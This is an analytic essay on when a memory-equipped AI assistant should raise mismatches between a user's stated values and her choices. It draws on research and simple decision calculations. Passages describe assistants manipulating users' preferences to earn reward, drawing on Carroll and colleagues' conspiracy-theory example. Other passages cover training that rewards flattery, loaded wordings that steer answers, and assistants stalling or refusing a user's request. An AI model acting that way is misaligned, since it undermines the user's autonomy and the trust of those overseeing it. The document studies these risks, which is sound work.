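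Most of these users had asked for a judgement, so the rates don't measure what happens when an assistant raises a mismatch unprompted. But raising one invites the same request. If the assistant reminds Maya of her January remark, she may well reply, "Am I being selfish?" Answering yes or no would replace her judgement with the assistant's. It could instead ask what the extra money or the time at home would mean to her, and let her weigh them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that memory could help here, because an assistant that knows a user's values might be less likely to distort them.

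### The assistant's own leaning

That suggestion assumes the assistant can tell a user's values from its own. In *Model vs. User* (October 2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested three open models, one Qwen and two Llama, in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Each conversation involved a conflict between two legitimate values. Some set self-direction (independence and free choice) against security (safety and stability), and others set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power (status and control).

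The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to measure which value the model was expressing. Before any steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and, more weakly, universalism over power. The researchers then steered the assistant towards one value, using written instructions or direct changes to its activations, while the simulated user argued for the other. The value the model initially favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether the assistant or the user was promoting it.

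However, when only the user pushed the assistant, and the researchers did not, it mostly moved towards the user's position. On universalism and power, a user arguing for power could reverse the assistant's leaning. On self-direction and security, where the initial leaning was stronger, the user could weaken it but not reverse it.

These models are small or ageing, and the classifier was only moderately accurate. Liscio and colleagues didn't check its labels for the conversations against human judgement, and no real users took part. The results can't establish which values a current commercial assistant favours, but they show that a model can favour one value before it has any information about the user. An apparent mismatch may therefore reflect the assistant's own tendency.

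Suppose Maya takes the Sunday shift because a steady income makes her feel safe. An assistant that favours self-direction might think she is giving up her free time to please her manager, and ask whether this is really what she wants. It would then be using her remark about Sundays to justify a question prompted by its own values. She could persuade it otherwise, but only after it had asked. The timing may make this worse. When self-direction conflicted with security, the Qwen model expressed its favoured value most strongly in its first reply, which is also where an assistant would usually raise a mismatch.

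Liscio and colleagues recommend testing a model in both directions of a conflict between values, and developers could test questions about mismatches the same way. For example, they could check whether the assistant would question Maya as readily if she had said in January that she wanted to get ahead at work, and in June had turned down a shift to be with her family. If it would ask only when she accepts a shift, the difference comes from the assistant.

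### Neutral and loaded wordings

Researchers haven't compared ways of asking Maya about her Sundays, but the evidence above gives reasons to prefer some wordings to others.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "In January you said you keep Sundays free for your family. Is this shift a one-off, or are you open to other Sundays too?" | She can check the source, and either answer is easy to give |
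| "How would you like me to handle weekend shifts from now on?" | She can give an answer the assistant hasn't thought of, with a little more effort |
| "So you still want your other Sundays free?" | "Yes" is easier than "no", whatever she wants |
| "But you've always put your family first. Are you sure?" | One remark becomes a lifelong commitment, and the shift becomes a betrayal of it |
| "Great to see you putting your career first! Shall I offer more Sundays?" | She receives praise for a change she never reported |
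| "Won't you regret missing that time with your children?" | She may feel guilty, or resent the pressure and take the shift anyway |

The first wording is neutral because it repeats what Maya said and when, without interpreting her behaviour. Even the mild "You usually keep Sundays for your family" claims more, since the assistant has one remark and no record of what she usually does. The open question doesn't quote her, so she is less likely to feel profiled. But it also hides the reason for asking, and she can't correct a January entry she doesn't know about.

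An assistant should be as careful about praising a user as about criticizing her. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback about their survey answers made US voters see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to competing candidates. The paper notes that the feedback was flattering, because it implied open-mindedness, and that calling the same people "wishy-washy" might have had a different result. If an assistant tells Maya she is ambitious or devoted, she may accept the description because she likes it.

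Careful wording can therefore make the user feel less judged and remove much of the pressure towards one answer, but some pressure remains because the assistant still chooses when to ask. If it questions Maya whenever she chooses work and never when she chooses her family, she will learn that choosing work needs defending, even if each question is neutral. The question also still interrupts her, and it reveals that the assistant has kept her remark, unless the assistant conceals why it is asking.

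Rewording the question does even less to prevent false reassurance. The questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment already gave a benefit and a drawback for each option, and people still checked less afterwards. The researchers propose that an assistant state which requirements it has checked and look hardest for errors in whatever it has asked about. They haven't tested either idea. In Maya's case, the assistant would follow her answer with something like, "I'll treat this as a one-off. But the shift ends at eight, and you said you need to be home by six. Do you still want it?"

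## When people act against what they say they value, which should the assistant follow?

Suppose by December Maya has worked 19 of the last 26 Sundays, but she still says her family comes first whenever the subject comes up. The assistant has heard her correctly and its records are complete. It has to decide whether her shifts or her words are better evidence of what she values, because it sometimes acts on its own initiative, such as when her manager asks which days she can work.

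Observing more Sundays won't settle whether Maya still holds her value. To estimate that, the assistant needed to know how often people who hold a value make exceptions to it, which depends on what holding a value means. Someone who works nearly three Sundays in four doesn't hold the value if holding it means acting on it, but can sincerely hold it if that means endorsing it on reflection. Two assistants using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about Maya's year and still write opposite entries in her user model.

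### What she does

The theory of *revealed preference*, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, infers what people want from what they choose. It is appealing because choosing one thing means giving up another. Maya can say that her children come first without giving anything up, but each time she works, she loses a day with them.

But a choice shows only which of the available options a person took. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) lists several reasons why actions can fail to match values. Circumstances may constrain people, they may be trading one value off against another, or they may have adapted their wishes to what they can get. Maya may be constrained, for instance, if her manager cuts the hours of anyone who refuses Sundays.

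A defender of revealed preference can describe the options more fully and say that Maya prefers a Sunday at work with a secure job to a Sunday at home with an insecure one. That is probably true, but it no longer answers the question, because a mother who works to keep her family housed would make the same choice as one who would rather be at work.

The theory also implies that Maya can't choose badly by her own standards, because whatever she chooses is what she prefers. Her regret on Sunday evening is therefore irrelevant. An assistant that took this view would tell her manager that she is available on Sundays. It would predict her behaviour well, but make it harder for her to refuse to work the next Sunday.

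### What she says

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to the same places, more than nine in ten of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Psychologists call such differences the *attitude–behaviour gap*. (The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, so this famous example is weaker than it looks.)

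Maya may say that her family comes first because parents are supposed to say so, and she may believe it for the same reason. Her words would then be a poor guide to what she does and perhaps to what she cares about.

The best reply is that she can use words, but not shifts, to state the standard by which she will judge her year, and to give reasons and limits, such as "only until the car is paid off". An assistant that followed her words would keep telling her manager that she is available to work Sundays only by exception. That would be inaccurate for most weeks, but she would still decide each time whether to work.

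### What she wants to want

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The second wish is a *second-order desire*, a desire about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt thought such desires help show which of a person's impulses are truly their own. On this account, the assistant should find out how Maya feels about wanting the extra money. If she wishes she wanted it less, the assistant should protect her Sundays. If she is at peace with wanting it, taking the shifts reflects her values.

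Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book on how to decide when one's values may change, gives two objections. One is that second-order desires often change with the desires they are about. If a year of Sunday shifts makes Maya more ambitious, it may also make her glad to be ambitious, and the assistant would have to choose between her old and new second-order desires. Appealing to third-order desires repeats the problem.

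The other objection is that nothing gives the higher desire priority. Someone who believes it is below 15 degrees but denies it is below 30 has to give up one of those views, and logic doesn't determine which. Likewise, if Maya wants the money and wishes she didn't, she could resolve the conflict by caring less about money or by no longer reproaching herself for wanting it.

Frankfurt argued that people can end the regress by committing themselves decisively to one of their desires. This is plausible, but it means the commitment matters more than the level of the desire. The assistant can't see a commitment in a list of shifts, and Maya may not have made one.

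### Who she is trying to become

Maya may also be trying to acquire a value she doesn't fully have yet. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards a value they can't yet properly appreciate, like someone who takes a music class to learn to love music. Suppose Maya grew up in a home where everyone worked all week, and an idle afternoon with her children still makes her restless. When she says that family comes first, she may be describing the person she hopes to be. Her 19 shifts would then show how far she has to go but wouldn't prove her insincere.

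*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a philosophy paper from Oxford, applies Callard's account to AI advisers. It first distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A visitor with one day in town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but can value both without contradiction. A would-be vegetarian who enjoys meat, by contrast, has two outlooks that directly oppose each other. She endorses the one on which the taste of meat shouldn't count at all, yet the taste still moves her. More deliberation may help the visitor, but it can't settle the vegetarian's conflict, because each of her outlooks rejects what the other treats as a reason.

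An aspiration can be a poor guide because it may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and it may change. Maya might picture herself as both a mother who is always at home and the youngest regional manager in the company. People can also use an aspiration to excuse anything, since Maya could count every Sunday at work as one more lapse while she tries to become a better person.

Callard's account offers a partial test. Aspirants work to understand the value they are after, whereas people who are merely weak-willed act as though they already had it and then fail. If Maya asks the assistant for ideas for a day out with her children, or swaps one shift a month to try one, she is probably aspiring. The assistant should help with those attempts, and it shouldn't tell her manager that every Sunday is open. If she has never done anything like this, the aspiration is a weak reason to override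 19 choices.

### Choosing for a self who does not exist yet

All four accounts run into difficulty when a decision will change the person who makes it. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines choices such as whether to have a child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. They can't simply consult their current values, because they may later judge the result by values they don't yet have.

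Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the group, using a weighted average of what the different selves value:

$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i\, U_i(a)$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is the value that self $i$ places on the outcome of choosing option $a$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight. Suppose Maya's company offers her a promotion that involves working every Sunday. She doesn't much want it now, but she expects that the job would make her more ambitious and that she would come to love it. The numbers are illustrative.

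| | Take the promotion | Keep her present job |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Maya now | 4 | 6 |
| Value to Maya in five years, if she has made that choice | 9 | 6 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.5 | 6 |
| Average with 70 percent of the weight on Maya now | 5.5 | 6 |

The better choice changes when the weight on her present self passes 60 percent. The assistant can't determine from her history what that weight should be. Pettigrew says a self should get more weight if it shares more memories, beliefs and values with the present one. But in a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he says these considerations still allow a wide range of weights. The method also assumes that the strength of different selves' values can be compared on a common scale, though philosophers disagree about whether this is possible.

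A person's past values can count too. One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, gave up time with her friends for years to prepare for a life in music, then suddenly preferred particle physics. Her old sacrifices helped her win a place to study it, so she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight. Similarly, if Maya once turned down a better-paid job to keep her Sundays free, she made a sacrifice for the value recorded in the January entry, and the assistant has some reason not to discard that entry as out of date.

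A change of values can be hard to tell from temptation. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a car accident on the way home, and asks for a priest as she dies. A log of their behaviour would record the same recent request in both cases. Yet Pettigrew thinks that Brenda has changed and that Bill probably hasn't, because Bill still holds his old values and fear has interfered with his acting on them.

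In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that people tend to side with the earlier preference in cases of temptation, such as wanting five minutes on social media and staying for thirty, but not when the change is deep and lasting. Maya's assistant can use this distinction as a guide, though not as a rule. If she agrees to shifts when her manager phones and regrets it by the evening, that looks like temptation. If she still approves of them months later, it looks more like a lasting change.

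Later approval may not settle the question, however, because Maya might be glad of the promotion if she took it and equally glad of her present job if she kept it. The assistant could then use "she'll thank me later" to justify whichever option it pushed her towards.

### Why a system can gain by changing what people want

That is especially worrying if developers train assistants to earn approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem with a mathematical model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn a high total score, or reward, under a scoring rule that never changes. In the paper's model, the person's way of scoring can change over time, and the system's actions can influence it.

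In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He dislikes them, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But seeing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points for each theory after that. By the third step, the system has scored more than it would have by leaving him alone. It can do this without any wish to manipulate Bob, because his reactions are just one more thing that affects its score.

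Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which influence can permanently change a person's preferences. If the average reward after the change would be higher than the best the system could get without influencing the person, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence them.

Maya's assistant could face the same incentive. Protecting her Sundays means repeated friction with her manager and may leave her only moderately satisfied. If the assistant instead persuaded her that ambitious people work weekends, she might be content for years after a week of annoyance, and a developer who measured her satisfaction would count that as a success.

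The obvious remedy is to specify more carefully whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this, described here as they would apply to Maya.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maya's at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Maya's at the end, looking back | If it has won her over, she approves of how it did so |
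| Initial reward | Maya's in January, permanently | It resists later changes of mind, even good ones |
| Natural shifts | That of the Maya who would have existed without the assistant | It can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maya's at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Doing nothing may be the only thing allowed |
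| Myopic reward | Maya's now, with no regard to the future | Influence that works immediately, like clickbait, still pays |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever version of Maya the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide what she should value |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Maya's, none of whom may end up worse off than without the assistant | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

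An assistant that relies on Maya's judgement from January can still change her, even though this approach may seem safest because it gives the assistant no reason to win her approval in June. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

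Carroll and colleagues say the usual way of training chatbots comes closest to final or myopic reward. People compare finished answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. This rewards a model for winning the reader's approval by any available means, including flattery.

The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. An action passes only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no assistant. Among the actions that pass, the system looks for one where any change that helped one version would hurt another. For Maya, accepting every Sunday shift would fail because the version of her who puts family first would object, and refusing them all would fail because the ambitious version would object. Finding her a weekday shift at the same pay would probably pass. But such options are often unavailable, and then the assistant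 can only do nothing.

These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would. Their simplicity strengthens the main point. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system knew all of a person's possible preferences and how they would change, and it still couldn't determine which ones to serve. The same numbers that describe Bob's conspiracy theories could describe influence that most people would welcome, so we can't distinguish manipulation from education from the mathematics alone.

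### Later proposals

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes of preference, such as those that come from careful thought, and may ignore the rest. This aim is reasonable, but it requires a standard of legitimacy, which Carroll and colleagues found missing.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to supply one. They object that ParetoUD will often recommend inaction, and even suggest that inaction always satisfies it, but inaction fails if some other option is better for one version of the person and worse for none. Their own proposal distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and lets a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change them.

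Inner coherence is one limit on how far these layers may conflict. In the example given, which is close to Maya's situation, someone works for money to support a family, and the work begins to undermine family life. An assistant that respected this limit would help Maya find a way of earning that served her family again.

However, the proposal's measure counts only how much the layers disagree, so Maya's conflict would shrink just as much if she stopped caring about her family. A second limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person wouldn't reject the outcome when looking back, but it relies on their final preferences, which the system may have shaped. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its further requirement to keep the system's influence within bounds, and someone still has to decide where those bounds lie. So far, the proposal is a mathematical sketch that nobody has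 tested on users.

A different worry is that an assistant may hold people back by being too faithful to who they were. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model users whose circumstances keep changing. Each user's values move towards whatever suits the new circumstances, while the assistant pulls them back towards its record of their old values. If the pull has strength $\alpha$ and the assistant updates its record at rate $\lambda$, a steady change in circumstances leaves the user behind by

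$$\text{lag} = \text{lag without the assistant} \times \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

If the pull is four times the rate of updating, the user lags five times as far behind. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to Pettigrew's view because an assistant that learns only from history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. Faster updating reduces the lag, but they warn that it may make the system swing back and forth.

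The strength of the pull is an assumption, so the model can't establish that assistants hold people back this much. Adapting to new circumstances also counts as a benefit in the model. But if Maya's workplace comes to expect everyone on Sundays, she might not want to adapt at all, and an assistant that reminded her of January could help her.

### Reasoning with the user

Lang proposes that the assistant should not decide alone which values to follow. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice that brings the two closer. The adviser faces what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem when the user rejects its picture of their aspirations. It can "drop anchor" and keep the old picture, which ignores real change, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever the user now says, even if it is an excuse.

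A user who says "I never wanted that" suggests that the assistant misread them, while one who says "I no longer want that" suggests that they changed their mind. But people who are failing to live up to their values may say either, and believe it. For example, someone who finds generosity expensive may conclude that morality doesn't demand it. Lang admits that in the hardest cases, it seems almost hopeless to tell such an excuse from a sincere change of mind through conversation.

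The proposed remedy is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser points out discrepancies between what users say, hope for and do, and both sides give reasons. Users have to defend only the claim that their values have changed, not the new values themselves. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser can't veto anything, but it can decline to revise its model of the user until it has better grounds.

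The assistant might say to Maya, "You've told me that family comes first, and you've worked 19 of the last 26 Sundays. Has something changed, or are the shifts getting in the way of what you want?" If she said she was saving for a house deposit, the assistant could record that reason next to both facts, without having to decide which one reflected her real values.

By default, the adviser supports the outlook that the user endorses on reflection, though the user can challenge it. Lang allows exceptions such as Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but helps him anyway. An adviser that always supported Huck's considered judgement would have wrongly supported turning Jim in.

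Lang also suggests using emotions as evidence. Feeling that you have betrayed yourself points to weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value points to real change. But guilt is probably a poor guide for Maya, since a parent who has come to care more about her career may feel guilty about it for years. Nobody has tested whether co-reasoning can distinguish such cases.

### Is this paternalism?

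*Paternalism* is interfering with people's choices for their own good. Maya asked for a shift, and a critic could fairly say that she shouldn't have to explain her family life to her software. Co-reasoning leaves the final choice to her, but having to justify a choice is still a burden, especially for people who can't easily put their reasons into words.

Lang's adviser also favours the user's old values. When the conversation is inconclusive, it leaves its model unchanged, so those values continue to guide its advice. Brenda, whose conversion was sudden, profound and hard to explain, would face the heaviest burden of proof, even though her change was genuine.

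Lang replies that nobody chooses free of influence. Advertisers, friends and family already push people, and Maya's manager is pushing her too, so an assistant that says nothing leaves her alone with that pressure. Users could also set how much their adviser challenges them, with a cautious setting as the default. These are good reasons to speak sometimes, but they don't give the assistant a right to push back on her behalf, particularly since its questions can shape her answers, as the last section described.

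A developer also can't answer the charge by showing that users were grateful afterwards. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Bob approves of his conspiracy theories in the same way.

The assistant has a better defence if the user consented in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If it hesitates, it is at least doing something she asked for, although whether it should hold out against her present wishes is disputed. Lang likewise is writing about advisers that people choose because they want to live up to their values. Maya, by contrast, made a remark about her Sundays to a general assistant and never asked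 it to hold her to it.

John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge, from *On Liberty* (1859), suggests how far an assistant may go. If a bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn the person about to cross it, Mill thought it right to pull them back, since they don't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk, one should warn them and let them decide. Maya's Sundays involve only a risk, and she knows far more about it than her assistant does. Pointing out the discrepancy once is like warning her, while refusing the shift, stalling, or asking again every week until she gives in would be like pulling her back.

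The assistant should therefore accept the shift she asks for, whichever account of her values is correct. Which account is correct matters more when the assistant acts without being asked. If her manager wants to know whether she is generally free on Sundays, the assistant should pass the question on to her, because neither her 19 shifts nor her January remark gives it permission to answer for her.

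## How should timing and the user's state change the decision?

So far, we have assumed that asking Maya about her Sundays always has a burden of 0.8. But the burden and the quality of her answer can both depend on when the assistant asks, so a question that isn't worth asking after a double shift may be worth asking on a quiet Saturday morning.

### Before, during or after the task

The assistant has two decisions to make about Maya's request, and they have different deadlines. Accepting the June shift may be final, but the assistant can revise its rule about her other Sundays at any time.

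| When the assistant raises the mismatch | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an act that Maya can't undo | "Your manager will treat this as final. Shall I send it?" | Can still prevent the mistake | Delays the task, however busy she is |
| At a natural break | It waits until she has sent the email she is writing | Takes less of her attention | The break may come too late |
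| After the task | "Accepted. Should I expect more Sundays like this?" | She gets what she asked for first | Can't save that Sunday |
| In a periodic review | On the first Saturday of the month, it lists several doubtful entries | One interruption covers them all | Wrong entries stay in use until then, and she may have forgotten why she took the shift |

Waiting can lead to worse results because the assistant keeps working from its old assumptions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in AI agents in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the expected number of steps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a tool-use benchmark, with four models that newer ones have since surpassed.

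| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (what to produce) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| An input (which data to use) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30 percent of the way through. Learning it at 70 percent made almost no difference, and in a test of code repair, learning a missing rule at 90 percent still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

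Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

$V(t)$ is the value of an answer at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to plan her whole summer, including shifts, childcare and trips. At the start, a perfect answer about her Sundays is worth 1.44. If half of the assistant's bookings already depend on her Sundays and it can't cancel any, the answer is worth at most 0.72, less than the burden of the question. So before it starts booking, the assistant should ask about values that shape the whole plan.

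When the models decided for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Across 100 office tasks per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of tasks, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Interruptions at natural breaks

Those tests measured how a delay affects the work. Most research on how delaying an interruption affects the person supports waiting for a natural break.

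Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 students while they edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. Each interruption was a full-screen news item for which the student had to choose a headline. Some items appeared at moments predicted to be good, such as just after the student corrected a spelling mistake, and others at moments predicted to be bad, such as during typing. Students found the program 43 percent more respectful of their work when it chose the good moments. They were also much less annoyed, though it's unclear by how much, because the paper describes 56 percent both as the fall in annoyance from the worst moments to the best and as the rise from the best to the worst. A rise of 56 percent corresponds to a fall of only 36 percent.

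Good timing improved how the students felt, but it didn't make them measurably faster at their tasks or at returning to them. That benefit still matters when an assistant asks about someone's family.

The experimenters in that study watched the screen and chose the moments by hand. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) built software to find such moments automatically. Sixteen people spent about two hours programming or drawing diagrams while notifications arrived, either immediately or at the next break the software detected. Waiting for a break reduced frustration by 20 percent and reaction time by 25 percent, and delayed messages by only about 90 seconds on average. Waiting helped even though the software detected only 52 to 59 percent of breaks.

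Participants wanted messages related to their task while they were still working on it, because otherwise they felt they had to go back to it. They preferred to get general news after they had finished. By that standard, the assistant should ask about Sunday shifts while Maya is still arranging her rota, at a pause between two steps. It can wait until the evening to ask about her taste in music.

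Recent studies of AI assistants suggest the same conclusion, although their evidence on timing is weaker. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers who used an assistant that made unrequested suggestions. Over five days, it made 229 suggestions at three kinds of moment.

| When the assistant spoke up | Offers | Programmer engaged | Programmer dismissed it |
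|---|---|---|---|
| After the programmer committed (saved) a finished piece of work | 155 | 52% | not reported |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the programmer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The researchers didn't assign the moments at random, and the assistant offered different help at each, so the type of help may explain some of the gap. A review of finished code may be more useful than a second try at an edit the programmer didn't want. One participant said offers after a rejection felt "like advertisement". Maya could have the same reaction if she turned down a suggestion and the assistant immediately asked whether her priorities had changed.

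*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier laboratory study with 18 programmers, found that help at task boundaries could still disrupt people's work. A version of the assistant with its own cursor, which showed where it was working, disrupted them less. Well-timed interruptions are therefore easier to accept when users can see that the assistant is about to speak.

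Timing also matters for reminders drawn from memory. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tested an assistant for smart glasses that watches the wearer's surroundings and has to speak up without being asked. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded 96 percent of the time when it was given the right memory at the right time, 38 percent without the right timing, and 15 percent without the right memory. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) found that current models struggled to choose when to speak in group conversations and tended to speak too early.

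### Waiting, but only until a deadline

*Bounded deferral* means holding a message until the user is free or a set deadline arrives, whichever comes first.

The method works well if people are seldom busy for long. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, examined three days of computer activity from 113 Microsoft employees, who had set their own rules for when they counted as busy. The average busy spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within two minutes. The paper also calculated the effect of holding email alerts for up to four minutes, using a week of data from two of the employees. Alerts during busy periods would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. The delays weren't tested on anyone, so this shows only that short waits could avoid many interruptions.

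The right deadline depends on the cost of waiting. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, write the total expected cost of a deadline $t$ as

$$W(t) = \bigl(c + f(t)\bigr)\,g(t) + \int_0^t -g'(s)\,f(s)\,ds$$

Here $c$ is the loss from interrupting a busy user, $f(t)$ is the loss from delaying the message until $t$, and $g(t)$ is the probability that the user is still busy then. The first part covers a user who stays busy until the deadline and suffers both the delay and the interruption. The integral covers a user who becomes free earlier and suffers only the delay.

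If the user has the same chance $\lambda$ of becoming free in each short interval, another moment's wait is worthwhile as long as

$$f'(t) < \lambda c$$

Suppose Maya is in a meeting, interrupting her would do 2 units of harm, and the meeting has a 5 percent chance of ending in any minute. Waiting one more minute avoids 0.1 units of harm on average, so the assistant should wait while a minute's delay does less harm than that. If her manager will give the shift to someone else at noon, delay does almost no harm until shortly before then. The assistant should hold its question until about 11:50 and interrupt her if she is still in the meeting.

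The same calculation can justify interrupting immediately. Suppose the user model records that Maya's son has a peanut allergy, and during the meeting she orders satay for his dinner. The restaurant will start cooking within minutes, so waiting risks far more harm than interrupting her would cause. This is why imminent harm overrides deferral. A fixed rule to interrupt for threats to life or health is still sensible, because the assistant could underestimate the danger.

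A question about Maya's general availability can wait for days, and the assistant will learn the answers to some questions without asking. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can keep searching while it waits for a person to reply, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. If Maya mentions on Thursday that the shift was a favour to a sick colleague, the assistant no longer needs to ask.

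Delay can also turn into avoidance. On most evenings an assistant can find some reason not to raise an awkward subject, and one trained to win approval has an incentive to look for it. Suppose a wrong Sunday rule does Maya 2 units of harm a month through missed shifts, and there is a 72 percent chance that the rule is wrong. Waiting three months for a better moment would then do 4.32 units of harm on average, more than five times the burden of the question. The assistant should therefore set a deadline when it first decides to wait, and shouldn't extend it just because she is busy again.

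### Questions saved for a review

A periodic review is a form of bounded deferral in which all the entries share one deadline. It suits entries the assistant is unlikely to use soon. It may also be easier on the user. In one experiment, people who received phone notifications in three daily batches reported less stress than usual, while those who received none felt more anxious.

The assistant still has to decide which questions to ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested a limit on the number of optional questions an agent may ask. They scored each question from 1 to 3 units of user attention, giving higher scores to questions that were hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference in effort agreed with the scores 75 percent of the time about which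 conversation took more.

Across eight models and four kinds of customer service, limiting agents to one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36 to 73 percent. The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score without a limit. Having the agent check each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers before asking it reduced the demand by a further 13 percent, with little loss in score. The memory stored the user's replies word for word, separately from facts the agent had looked up, so that the agent wouldn't see that a larger size was in stock and assume the user wanted to exchange.

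All the users were simulated, and the limit applied within one conversation. Under a monthly limit, the assistant would have to choose between asking Maya about her Sundays and asking about her diet, her budget or her taste in films. The question about her Sundays would probably take priority, since so many later decisions depend on the answer.

### What exhaustion changes

Even a well-timed question can come at a bad moment in Maya's life. If she is exhausted, the question is a greater burden on her, her answer may be less reliable, and her request may be weaker evidence of what she values. Each effect changes a different number in the calculation, and they don't all favour the same response.

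As before, there is a 28 percent chance that she still holds the value, and the loss is 10 for wrongly dropping the rule or 2 for wrongly keeping it. Suppose she is so tired that her answer is right only 80 percent of the time, whether or not she still holds the value.

| What Maya says | What the assistant does | How it can go wrong | Chance of that | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She still wants her Sundays | Keeps the rule | She doesn't | 14.4% | 0.29 |
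| She no longer needs them | Drops the rule | She does | 5.6% | 0.56 |

Her answer reduces the total loss from 1.44 to 0.85, a gain of 0.59. That is less than the 0.8 burden of asking, even before counting the extra burden a question places on a tired person. At 0.8, her answer has to be right about 85 percent of the time to justify asking. If exhaustion raises the burden to 1.2, that threshold rises to about 94 percent.

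The assistant can instead accept tonight's shift, keep the rule and ask on Saturday morning. If she then answers reliably, the question has a value of 1.44 and a burden of 0.8. Waiting has no downside unless the assistant has to use the rule before Saturday.

The direction of Maya's mistakes can matter more than their number. Suppose that when she is tired, she says "keep things as they are" whenever it is true, and also 40 percent of the time when it isn't. Her answer is right only 71 percent of the time, but it is worth 0.86, because most of her mistakes merely preserve a cautious rule. If she instead tends to say "fine, drop it", including 40 percent of the time when she still wants her Sundays, she is right 89 percent of the time. Yet her answer is worth only 0.32, because her few mistakes do more harm. If the assistant must ask her tonight, it should make the safer answer easier to give.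 It should also treat "yes, whatever" as permission for this shift only.

Exhaustion can also make her request weaker evidence that she has given up the value. If she finds it hard to refuse her manager when she is worn out, the chance that she would ask for a Sunday shift while still holding the value might be 40 percent instead of 10. The probability that she still holds it would then fall from 70 percent to only 61, instead of to 28. Even a perfect answer would then be worth less than 0.8, so the assistant should keep the rule without asking.

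### Do stress and fatigue really distort choices?

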